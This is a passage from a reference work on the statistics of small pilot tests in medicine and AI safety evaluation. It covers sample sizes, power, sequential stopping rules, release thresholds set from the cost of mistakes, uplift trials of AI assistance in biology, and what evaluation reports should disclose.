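where N is the total number of people in two equal groups. With 20 people per group, the uncertainty is 4/√40, or about 0.63 either way. A full trial needs about 16/d² people per group for 80% power.

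Suppose a treatment's true effect is 0.3, so a full trial needs about 178 people per group. Researchers who don't know this run a pilot with 20 people per group. They give up if the measured effect is below 0.2, and otherwise use it to set the size of the full trial. They will give up about 38% of the time. Half the time, the pilot will overestimate the effect and the full trial will be too small. For example, if the pilot gives an effect of 0.5, they will recruit 64 people per group and have about a 40% chance of detecting the true effect. They will run a large enough trial only about 12% of the time.

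In an example from Leon and colleagues, a pilot with 18 people per group finds an effect of 0.50, with a confidence interval from −0.17 to 1.17. A full trial would need 576 people per group to detect an effect the size of the lower end, and 12 per group for the upper end. But 576 isn't an upper limit, because the interval includes zero and no trial is large enough to detect an effect of zero. Leon and colleagues recommend basing the size of a trial on the smallest effect that would matter to patients, much as Card and colleagues do for language tests.

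Some researchers still base a trial's sample size on the effect estimated in a small pilot. *Evaluating a stress management intervention effects on post-ICU syndrome in families*, a trial protocol, uses a pilot with five people per group. The planners cautiously chose the smallest of three estimated effects, 1.13, but all three came from the same ten people, and the interval around 1.13 ran from −0.21 to 2.47. By the formula above, an effect of 1.13 requires about 13 people per group, while an effect of 0.5 requires 64.

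### What a pilot can show

CONSORT is a set of guidelines for reporting randomised trials. Eldridge, Chan and colleagues (2016) extended it to pilot trials in *CONSORT 2010 statement*. They say a pilot should address whether a larger trial can and should go ahead, and how. They ask researchers to explain how those aims justify the number of participants, and to report any criteria they set in advance for going ahead, changing the plan or stopping. They advise against formally testing whether the treatment works.

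The criteria can be concrete. NCCIH's *Pilot Studies*, guidance from a US government centre for research on complementary medicine, gives the example of requiring at least 70% of participants to attend at least 8 of 12 sessions. For the invented pilot, the company could have decided in advance to run a larger Swahili test only if a native speaker approved at least 45 of the 50 translations, and otherwise to fix the translations first.

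NCCIH also warns that researchers can't conclude a treatment is safe just because a pilot raised no safety concerns. A death or repeated serious harm in a pilot would still matter, just as one reproducible harmful answer shows that a model can give it.

Pilots don't predict practical matters very precisely either. *Pilot Trial Characteristics, Postpilot Design Modifications, and Feasibility of Full-Scale Trials* (Ying and Ehrhardt, 2023) compared 249 pilots with the full trials that followed. The median pilot had 53 participants and the median full trial 264. On average, 47% of the people screened for a pilot were eligible and willing to join, compared with 41% for a full trial. Individual pairs differed much more, and in a quarter of them the pilot's figure exceeded the full trial's by at least 47% of the average of the two. The comparison leaves out every pilot whose results led researchers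 not to run a full trial.

Part of this variation is sampling error. If 24 of 30 participants complete a pilot, the 95% Wilson interval for the completion rate runs from 63% to 90%. Teresi, Yu and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Guidelines for Designing and Evaluating Feasibility Pilot Studies* that 30 people per group may be enough to show that a study is feasible, but that estimating such rates may take at least 70. An AI team faces the same limit when it uses 30 answers to estimate how often its judge agrees with people.

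### How much the effects shrank

von Klinggraeff, Pfledderer and colleagues (2024), in *Are the Risk of Generalizability Biases Generalizable?*, measured how effects changed in 47 pairs of preliminary and larger trials. The trials tested programmes to change behaviour, such as smoking and drinking. The researchers looked for features that could flatter a pilot, such as having an expert deliver a programme that less-trained staff would deliver later. Where the larger trial removed such a feature, the effect fell by an average of 0.38 standard deviations. But it also fell by an average of 0.24 in pairs without these features, which made it 51% to 67% smaller than in the pilot.

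Most of the fall therefore probably has another cause. Selection is a likely cause, because researchers can get funding for a larger trial more easily when the pilot looks promising, and promising results are exaggerated on average.

The drop in effect after a pilot varies too much for a standard correction. *How effective are physical activity interventions when they are scaled-up* reports that one exercise programme kept 31% of its original effect when it expanded, while another kept 69% after 12 weeks and 106% after a year. In *Guided Self-Help Works*, a trial of a mental-health app, the effects were 0.4 to 0.54, larger than the pilot's 0.3. However, the planners expected about 75% of participants to finish and wanted 191 finishers per group, but only 101 finished in one group and 79 in the other.

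Early success can also mislead in drug trials. *22 Case Studies*, a report by the US Food and Drug Administration, describes promising results from mid-sized phase 2 trials that larger phase 3 trials failed to confirm. The larger trials failed to confirm effectiveness in 14 cases, safety in one, and both in seven. Some of the phase 2 trials were relatively large. In some cases, a treatment produced the expected short-term result but no long-term benefit, which adding more patients to the phase 2 trial wouldn't have revealed.

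The FDA chose these cases because the results diverged, so they don't give a failure rate. *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* found that roughly half of the drugs entering late-stage development fail during or after their main trials, mostly because of concerns about safety or effectiveness, even though they had passed earlier tests. This doesn't mean that half of the early results were wrong, because a drug can have a real effect that is too small to justify its risks.

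Sometimes a large study only appears to contradict a small one. Early trials of one treatment suggested that a single injection caused less bleeding in the brain than a slow infusion, and later trials suggested the opposite. *Meta-analysis of randomized phase II trials to inform subsequent phase III decisions* used the early trials to calculate a prediction interval, which is a plausible range for the odds ratio in a new trial, allowing for the true effect to vary between trials. The interval ran from 0.05 to 3.79, and all the later estimates fell inside it. The early trials were therefore compatible with almost any later result, and it was a mistake to treat their average as a forecast.

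### Small trials of AI assistance

AI developers run uplift trials to measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, usually by comparing people who have the model with people who have only the internet. Qualified participants are hard to find, so the groups are often small.

The Claude Mythos Preview system card describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates each wrote a plan for a specialised procedure. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the 10 who used Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. In an earlier trial, 10 people using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6.

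On these averages, Opus 4.6 was less helpful than Opus 4.5, the model it replaced, but the results can't establish which helped more. The people using Opus 4.5 had four days to finish instead of three, and with ten people per group, the standardised difference is uncertain by about 0.9 either way.

Anthropic reports that the 12 people in the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than six people with only the internet. With groups this small, a difference has to be about one standard deviation to be statistically significant. The model probably did help, but the trial may well have exaggerated how much.

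The trial provides clearer evidence on the question Anthropic set in advance, which was whether people using the model would average fewer than 1.8 critical failures. The best of the 12 plans had two critical failures. If half of all such people could get below 1.8 with the model's help, there would be a one in 4,096 chance that none of 12 did. The evidence about rare successes is much weaker, because the 95% upper bound on the share of similar people who could get below 1.8 is 22%.

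That bound matters more in a second trial, in which ten people each wrote a plan for a catastrophic scenario. Anthropic would have treated even one credible plan that relied heavily on the model as a sign of notable capability. Graders found none, but the upper bound on the share of similar people who could produce such a plan is 26%.

Anthropic still relied on few people to evaluate a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the company's published evidence on chemical and biological weapons, estimates that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, with only three judging chemical risks. The reviewers agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed the relevant threshold, but urged Anthropic to recruit more experts and let outsiders check its conclusions.

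### A trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues ran a much larger randomised trial in the summer of 2025. Its 153 novices worked without human guidance in a biology laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, about half of them with language models as well as the internet. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff assessing the results didn't know each participant's group. The few earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten or fewer participants.

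Among people with language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without (p = 0.76). In the hierarchical model, the success rate on a typical task with language models was between 0.74 and 2.62 times the rate without them (95% credible interval). This is good evidence against a very large average benefit, but it doesn't rule out a doubling.

The team had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with language models and 18.8% without, which would have given about 90% power with 75 people per group. Specialists and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 27.0% and 12.0%, which were closer to the actual rates but still far too high. At the 6.6% rate seen without language models, detecting a doubling with 80% power would take about 320 people per group.

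Hong and colleagues say the work was considerably harder than expert advice and pilot testing had suggested. The preparations therefore led to an underpowered trial, as Kraemer and colleagues had warned, although the planners also misjudged how many people would succeed without AI. One task was much easier than expected. Hong and colleagues suggest future teams may need larger pilots just to estimate these baseline rates.

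A trial with ten people per group would have shown very little. At the full trial's completion rates, the chance that nobody in either group finished would have been about 30%. Language models appeared to help most on one task, where success rates were 68.8% with them and 55.3% without. Even if those were the true rates, a trial with ten people per group would have shown no advantage for language models about 35% of the time.

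The researchers got more data by recording partial progress. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the language-model group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. These 21 results aren't independent, because people who complete a late step have usually completed the earlier ones. An exploratory analysis that accounted for the order of the steps put the probability that language models helped people progress at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

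In this trial, novices did physical work with models from mid-2025, while in Anthropic's, trained biologists wrote plans with newer models. This trial is therefore not a larger repeat of Anthropic's, and the novices' low completion rate doesn't show that Anthropic overestimated how much its models help experts.

### Larger repeats of tests made of prompts

A few of the studies described earlier allow similar comparisons for automated tests. In Gaikwad's small test of Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between English and five other languages was 7 to 11 percentage points. In the larger test by Al Sahili and colleagues, the gap was 11 points for Hindi and 17 for Bengali. The gap was in the same direction in both tests, but we can't tell whether the first estimate was too small, because the teams used different prompts and counted different things.

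When OpenAI checked its forecasts from simulated conversations against real use, they were also more accurate about direction than size. Anthropic's 24-hour test of Mythos Preview caught some early signs of trouble but not the most concerning behaviours. Zhou and colleagues used their pilot mostly to improve the design of their main study.

These cases suggest that a small safety test is more useful for spotting a problem than for measuring it. They are too few and too varied to show how much a harm rate typically changes when testers collect more data. The company therefore has no good reason to cut model D's estimated harm rate in Swahili from 20% to 10% just because effects halved in behavioural trials.

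### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Testing another prompt costs much less than enrolling another patient. Suppose the company in the invented pilot used the English results for A and D, 4% and 12%, to plan a larger comparison. The usual formula would call for about 180 prompts per model. If the true rates were 5% and 10%, that comparison would have only about 43% power. A clinical team might have to accept such a mistake, but the company can plan for a smaller difference and test 430 prompts per model, or 1,000.

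When prompts are easy to add, testers may be tempted to keep adding them until they find a significant difference. If they add prompts in five equal batches, check for significance after each batch and stop at the first p-value below 5%, they will find a difference about 14% of the time even when no real difference exists. They should fix the number of prompts in advance or use a stricter threshold at each check. Leon and colleagues also advise against adding pilot data to the main results unless researchers planned to do so from the start and controlled the risk of false positives.

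Human trials of AI assistance still take a lot of time. Participants in Hong and colleagues' study attended an average of 37 sessions each, for a total of more than 22,000 hours. Models also change before such trials can finish, whereas a drug is usually the same substance in its first and last trials. Developers released two new models during the eight-week study, and its results came out six months after it ended. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 worry that slow evaluations by experts may become outdated for this reason.

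A slow trial can still help later teams plan. The success rate of people without AI should change more slowly than the models do, so the 6.6% that Hong and colleagues measured is a better starting point for a similar trial than the 18.8% they had assumed.

Testers also choose their prompts, while clinicians recruit patients who meet set criteria. If a team builds its larger test around the kinds of prompts that led to harmful responses in the pilot, the harm rate will probably rise even though the model hasn't changed. If the team instead rewords each of the original 50 prompts ten times, the larger test will keep most of the error that came from the pilot's chance selection of prompts.

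Medicine and AI safety may also differ in which pilot results are followed up. In medicine, a promising pilot often leads to a larger trial, where researchers may discover that the pilot exaggerated the benefit. An alarming safety pilot may get similar scrutiny, but a reassuring one can lead straight to release, in which case public use of the model provides the first larger sample.

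## How much evidence each deployment decision needs

How much evidence a company needs before acting on a pilot depends on the claim it wants to make and the consequences of being wrong. To check the decision, outsiders need at least the number of test items, the number of harmful answers and the rule the company used to decide. Published evaluations often leave these out.

### What published evaluations disclose

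For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmark papers from leading machine-learning and language conferences. They found that 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Arawjo describes this slightly more broadly, as the share of papers that report any statistics. Only 17.1% of the papers chose any of their items at random from a defined set of tasks, although the usual statistical formulas assume random sampling.

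These figures describe academic habits up to 2024. All the papers introduced new benchmarks, and only 8.1% of those benchmarks concerned alignment. The percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately.

Kaur reviewed nine public documents from developers and found only one result reported with both an exact count of failures and an exact number of trials. This was presumably the 4 failures in 328 prompts from Anthropic's Claude 2 model card, which was among the nine. None of the documents reported how strongly the answers to related prompts were correlated. The review is weak evidence about current practice, because Kaur calls it preliminary and Claude 2 dates from 2023.

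*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the prompt template. The survey used public databases, so some of these settings may appear in the original reports. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually have nothing to compare a developer's figure with. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold about half the time.

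### What official guidance asks for

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the shared advice of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. It recommends using a power analysis, where possible, to choose the number of items, and reporting an interval or standard error with every result. It also recommends doing small trial runs before the full test, and checking any automated judge against human labels.

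The Network warns against tuning a test and reporting its results on the same items. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final result, though it says the absolute size of each set matters more. With 50 prompts, this split would leave only 10 to 15 for the final result. A team that wanted to keep 299 would need about 1,000 to 1,500 in total.

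This guidance mostly concerns capabilities. The Network excludes red-teaming, trials with human participants, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which make up most of what a safety pilot measures. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, opened a draft of voluntary guidelines for comment, as announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University researchers who commented on the draft quote its introduction as saying that it focuses on capabilities, though many of its practices also apply to other properties of models.

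The Network doesn't set a minimum number of items, and neither does NIST in its separate work on statistical models. NIST instead asks evaluators to state what they are estimating and what they are assuming. Arawjo complains that official bodies call for confidence intervals without saying which methods work for small samples.

Even a correctly calculated interval can be too narrow. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that standard intervals leave out variation from prompt wording, temperature and the choice of judge, and that this problem gets worse with more data. Suppose these choices typically shift a measured harm rate by 3 percentage points either way and the true rate is 10%. A standard 95% interval would then contain the true rate about 89% of the time with 50 items but only about 45% with 1,000,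 because adding items narrows the interval without reducing the shift. A large test therefore needs several judges and prompt wordings even more than a small one does.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models advanced enough to pose what EU law calls systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons. Developers who sign it commit to rigorous evaluations. The code's glossary lists "large enough sample sizes", statistical significance and power among the ways to show rigour, but gives no numbers. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can comply with the law in other ways, and the Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026.

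Under one provision, the results of a light test can help determine how much further testing a model gets. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older one if, among other conditions, the new model scores no higher than the older one, "within a negligible margin of error", on light benchmarks where high scores indicate dangerous capabilities. The developer then doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators or, under the European Commission text, publish a summary of its report on the model.

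This is a non-inferiority test without a stated margin. If two equally capable models get different results on 10% of items, the test needs about 1,540 items to have 80% power with a two-percentage-point margin. The code does tell developers to allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin". A developer following this would run the full assessment when a small benchmark is inconclusive.

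### Setting a threshold from the cost of mistakes

Kaur derives a threshold for release from the harm each of the two possible mistakes would do. Let O be the odds, before testing, that the model is unsafe. Let L be the loss ratio, the harm from releasing an unsafe model divided by the harm from needlessly delaying an acceptable one. A result with likelihood ratio Λ changes the odds to O × Λ.

Release has the lower expected cost when the probability that the model is unsafe, times the cost of releasing it, is no greater than the probability that it is acceptable, times the cost of delay. Rearranging this gives O × Λ ≤ 1/L, or

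Λ ≤ 1/(L × O).

Suppose a model is equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable, and releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one. To justify release, the test results must be at most 0.01 times as likely from an unsafe model as from an acceptable one. If a 1% harm rate counts as unsafe and half that rate as acceptable, reaching this threshold takes 915 answers with no harmful ones. It takes 9,204 for an unsafe rate of 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%, again with half the unsafe rate as acceptable.

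The table applies the same formula to other costs and starting beliefs, still comparing a 1% harm rate with 0.5%.

| Probability before testing that the model is unsafe | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 458 clean answers | 915 | 1,829 |
| 10% | 21 | 478 | 1,393 |
| 1% | none | 2 | 917 |

When the odds are even, raising L from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the number of answers needed, because that number grows with the logarithm of L. Lowering the harm rate that counts as unsafe from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the number by ten. A company and a regulator who disagree about how bad an accident would be may therefore still roughly agree on the size of the test, if they agree on which harm rate is unacceptable.

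The bottom row shows that the rule is easy to misuse. A manager who is already 99% sure that a model is safe needs almost no testing at L = 100, and none at L = 10. The starting probability should therefore come from evidence that others can check, such as the results of similar models, and the company should state it before the test. A sceptical reader can then repeat the calculation with a different value.

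Requiring 915 clean answers in a row is realistic only for models that are much safer than the acceptable harm rate of 0.5%. A model at that rate would meet the requirement only about 1% of the time. The company could still release it after some failures, because each harmful answer doubles the likelihood ratio and about 138 further clean answers cancel out that increase. On average, such a model would need about 3,000 answers to reach the threshold.

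Some decisions need far less evidence than a release does. Suppose the company in the invented pilot must buy either A or D, which cost the same and work equally well. Either wrong choice would be equally bad, so L is 1. If the company also began with no preference, any evidence in A's favour is enough to choose it. The difference doesn't have to be statistically significant for the company to buy A, though it would for the company to advertise A as safer. If A costs more, the company must decide whether the likely reduction in harm is worth the extra money.

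### Why one failure can outweigh a clean pilot

Testing whether a model has a dangerous ability is different from measuring how often it gives harmful answers. Suppose a company initially estimates a 1% chance that its model has a dangerous ability, and a model with that ability would show it in 1% of attempts. If the model has the ability, a pilot with 50 independent attempts would reveal it about 39% of the time. Suppose also that a model without the ability has a 1% chance of producing a false alarm that survives checking.

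A single confirmed failure in the pilot raises the chance that the model has the ability from 1% to about 28%, which can change the decision. A clean pilot lowers the chance only to about 0.6%, so the company learns little from it.

A mistaken delay is usually easier to reverse than a mistaken release. A company can end a delay at any time, but it can't withdraw dangerous instructions that users have already copied, or a model whose weights it has published. One reproduced failure can therefore justify delaying a release while the company investigates, even though the investigation may show that the failure is harmless or already covered by a filter.

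This asymmetry is weaker for mild, common harms. A company that tolerates mildly offensive remarks in 5% of answers should expect two or three in a pilot of 50, so one such remark is no reason to delay deployment. It may still justify an easy fix, such as adding a missing word to a filter. Testers then need new prompts of the same kind, because the fix may work only on the original prompt.

### Testing in stages

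A company doesn't have to fix the size of a test in advance. It could start with 50 prompts and add more only if the result is unclear. But each additional look at the results increases the chance of getting a low p-value by luck. The false-alarm rate of 14% for five looks, mentioned earlier, rises to 19% for ten and about 25% for twenty. A team that could keep adding prompts forever would eventually find a statistically significant difference even if none existed.

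One remedy is to use a stricter threshold at every look. For five equally spaced looks, stopping only if the p-value is below about 1.6% keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. Another version, common in medical trials, is extremely strict at first and relaxes to about 4% at the last look. It makes early stops rare but loses little power if the test runs to the end.

Abraham Wald's sequential test, published in 1945, uses the likelihood ratio instead of a p-value. Suppose a 5% harm rate is acceptable and 10% is not. The ratio starts at 1. Each harmful answer doubles it, and each harmless answer multiplies it by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. Testers fail the model if the ratio reaches 19, pass it if the ratio falls to 1/19, and otherwise keep testing. This gives an error rate of about 5% in each direction, even though they check after every answer.

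A model that gives no harmful answers passes after 55 items. The test takes about 160 items on average for a model whose true rate of harmful answers is 5%, and about 130 for one whose rate is 10%. It takes longest for models with rates between these two, averaging about 230 items. A fixed-size test with the same error rates takes about 290.

In the invented pilot, A gave one harmful answer to 50 French prompts. That gives a ratio of about 1/7, so the test would continue, and A would pass after another 19 clean answers in French. D's 10 harmful answers in Swahili give a ratio of about 118, well past the limit for failure. But this isn't a valid sequential test, because the company singled out D's result only for being the highest of 16 results. It would have to reset the ratio to 1 and test D on new Swahili prompts.

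Testers using Kaur's threshold can also check the results as often as they like, because a model with the unsafe harm rate has at most a 1% chance of its likelihood ratio ever falling to 0.01. Both methods assume independent items, so testers should use unrelated prompts in a random order.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a program for the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing when a Bayesian credible interval becomes narrower than a chosen width, or when further answers have almost stopped narrowing it. The program applies this rule to repeated answers to a single item and, with a hierarchical model, to a group of items. The items must come in random order, and their order within a group must carry no information.

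Pilditch tested the rule in nine settings, which combined three kinds of score with low, middling and high performance. Each setting had about 2,000 planned trials, with some 200 items repeated ten times. He let every test run to the end and then checked where the rule would have stopped. Stopping there would have cut the number of trials by 57% to 97% and changed the score by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most. For yes-or-no scores, which are the kind most similar to a harm rate, the rule would have cut 59% to 84% of the trials.

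These savings depend on the original plan. Testing the same item ten times is often wasteful, so the savings would probably be smaller for a test of 2,000 different questions, each asked once. The required width was also 5 points, which is too wide to distinguish a 1% harm rate from a 3% one.

A rule that stops testing once the interval is narrow enough can stop too early when harms are rare, because intervals for rates near zero are narrow. With a simple Bayesian model that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand, about 80 answers, all harmless, would give a 97% interval less than 5 percentage points wide. At a measured harm rate of 10%, reaching that width would take nearly 700 answers. A model with a 2% harm rate gives 80 harmless answers in a row about a fifth of the time, so the test could end early by luck.

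Pilditch's program guards against this by multiplying the width by five when the estimated score is below 1%. In the simple model, testing would then continue for more than 400 clean answers. The safeguard applies only to low scores, so testers must score a harmful answer as 1 and a harmless one as 0. If they recorded the share of safe answers instead, a good model would score near 100% and the program would use its ordinary, less cautious rule. None of the nine tests measured harm or had a score low enough to trigger the safeguard, though Pilditch tested it separately.

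### Whether small tests should drive decisions

Beyer and colleagues argue that common safety datasets, typically with 100 to 500 harmful prompts, are too small for reliable comparisons. An attack that works on 75 of 150 prompts has a 95% interval for its success rate of about 42% to 58%. If every team tests on its own small subset of prompts, anyone who wants a fair comparison has to rerun all the earlier methods.

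Beyer and colleagues also make the case for small tests. Some tests need a lot of computation even with few prompts. One standard automated attack runs the model 256,000 times per prompt by default, so a university laboratory might be unable to test it on 1,000 prompts. Small tests also let researchers try ideas quickly, and they are enough when an effect is very large. Beyer and colleagues cite a study that showed very high attack success rates with only 50 prompts. If an attack succeeds on all 50, the lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 93%, so more prompts would hardly change anyone's view of whether it works.

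A small test can also be a useful screen. Suppose a company stops a model for repairs if it gives 6 or more harmful answers to 50 prompts, and sends every other model on to a larger test. This screen would stop 95% of models with a true harm rate of 20%, but only 4% of those with a rate of 5%. It would pass about 62% of models with a rate of 10%, so it works well before a larger test but is a poor basis for release. In the invented pilot, it would stop five of the 16 cells, including three of D's four. If every cell had a true rate of 5%, it would stop fewer than one on average.

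Speed is the strongest reason to rely on a small pilot when a company can limit the damage while it waits for more data. Anthropic ran a 24-hour check of Mythos Preview before its own staff, whom it could monitor, began using the model. By comparison, under the European Commission code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. Cost is a weak reason to keep a pilot small when testing ordinary chatbot prompts, which are cheap to run, but a strong one for attacks by experts and laboratory trials.

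Beyer and colleagues propose a compromise: each dataset comes with a small fixed subset for quick experiments, but any headline claim requires the full set. They worry that people will come to accept results from the subset as sufficient. That seems likely whenever people like the small test's result, so a company should decide before the pilot which results will lead to a larger test.

### What a pilot's report should contain

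Kaur offers a reporting template with 22 fields to fill in for each model and category of harm. The fields include the exact number of independent trials and harmful answers, the number of answers per prompt, the correlation between related answers, and an upper bound on the harm rate. The template also includes the smallest difference the test was meant to detect, the likelihood ratio, and the loss ratio and prior odds used to set the threshold. The last fields cover how well the results carry over to other wordings, new kinds of attack and real use.

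Kaur is too optimistic in saying that the template needs only data a laboratory already has. Laboratories would have to do extra work to test other wordings and new attacks, and to estimate how often an attack succeeds against dangerous models and against acceptable ones. Kaur acknowledges that the rate for acceptable models is harder to estimate.

A small pilot needs less. Its report should give the counts for every cell, the exact model version and date, the source of the prompts, the judge and any human checks, the number of comparisons, and the decision rule. It should also include the results for each prompt, which outsiders need for a paired analysis, or at least the number of prompts on which each pair of models disagreed. If publishing the prompts would help attackers, the developer can replace them with labels and still publish the results. For D in Swahili, the developer would report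 that 10 of 50 single answers were harmful, that this was the highest of 16 cells, and that nobody had yet checked the translations.

Kaur also recommends registering the categories, sampling plan and decision criteria before the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls advance registration best practice. Anthropic set its limit on critical failures this way in its biology trial, so readers could check the result against a rule that the company hadn't fitted to the data.

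### Standards for each kind of claim

The standards in this table are this reference's own synthesis, not those of any regulator or institute. The sample sizes assume independent prompts and accurate judgments, so larger samples would be needed if the prompts were related or the judge unreliable.

| Claim | Design | Sample | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failure exists | Any search method. Repeat the failure in a fresh session and have a person confirm that it is harmful. | One reproducible case | The model version, the settings and the number of attempts made |
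| A common harm is below a limit | New prompts that resemble real use, with the limit set in advance and a human check of the judge | For a 5% limit, 59 clean answers, or 124 with at most two harmful. For a 1% limit, 299 clean answers. | Both counts, the exact upper bound and the kinds of use left out |
| One model is safer than another | The same new prompts, software and judging rules for both models, with a check for judge bias on each | About 430 prompts to distinguish 5% from 10%, or 150 to 310 if the models often fail on the same prompts | The prompts on which only one model failed, and an interval for the difference |
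| A model is less safe in one language | Prompts that native speakers have written or checked, and human labels in both languages | As for two models, plus at least 30 human labels per language | Results for each language, translation errors and the number of languages compared |
| Models in general behave this way | Models from many developers, all tested on the same prompts | At least six unrelated models if all agree, and preferably 20 or more, with several hundred prompts each | Results for each model, grouped by developer, with test dates |
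| A rare, severe harm is absent | Expert attacks that testers have also tried on a model known to be dangerous, plus safeguards and monitoring | Prompts alone would take about 300,000 clean answers to rule out a rate of one in 100,000 | The upper bound, the attacks' success rate on the dangerous model, and a statement that absence remains unproven |

The last row gives no sample size for expert attacks because their value depends more on how well they distinguish dangerous models from acceptable ones than on their number.

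A company should choose the row that matches its decision. Suppose the company in the invented pilot wants to launch A in Swahili and accepts harm rates below 5%. It needs the evidence in the second row for this one cell, and doesn't have to prove that A is safer than D or that language models in general are safe in Swahili. With 124 new prompts and at most two harmful answers allowed, A would pass about 87% of the time if its true harm rate were 1%.

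If A's true rate were 3%, A would meet the limit but pass the test only about 28% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take a test of about 630 prompts, with more harmful answers allowed. The company therefore needs a rough idea of A's true rate before it can choose the size of the test. The pilot found 4 harmful answers in 50, which suggests that A may not meet the limit. A sensible next step would be to read those four answers and fix any common cause before running the larger test.
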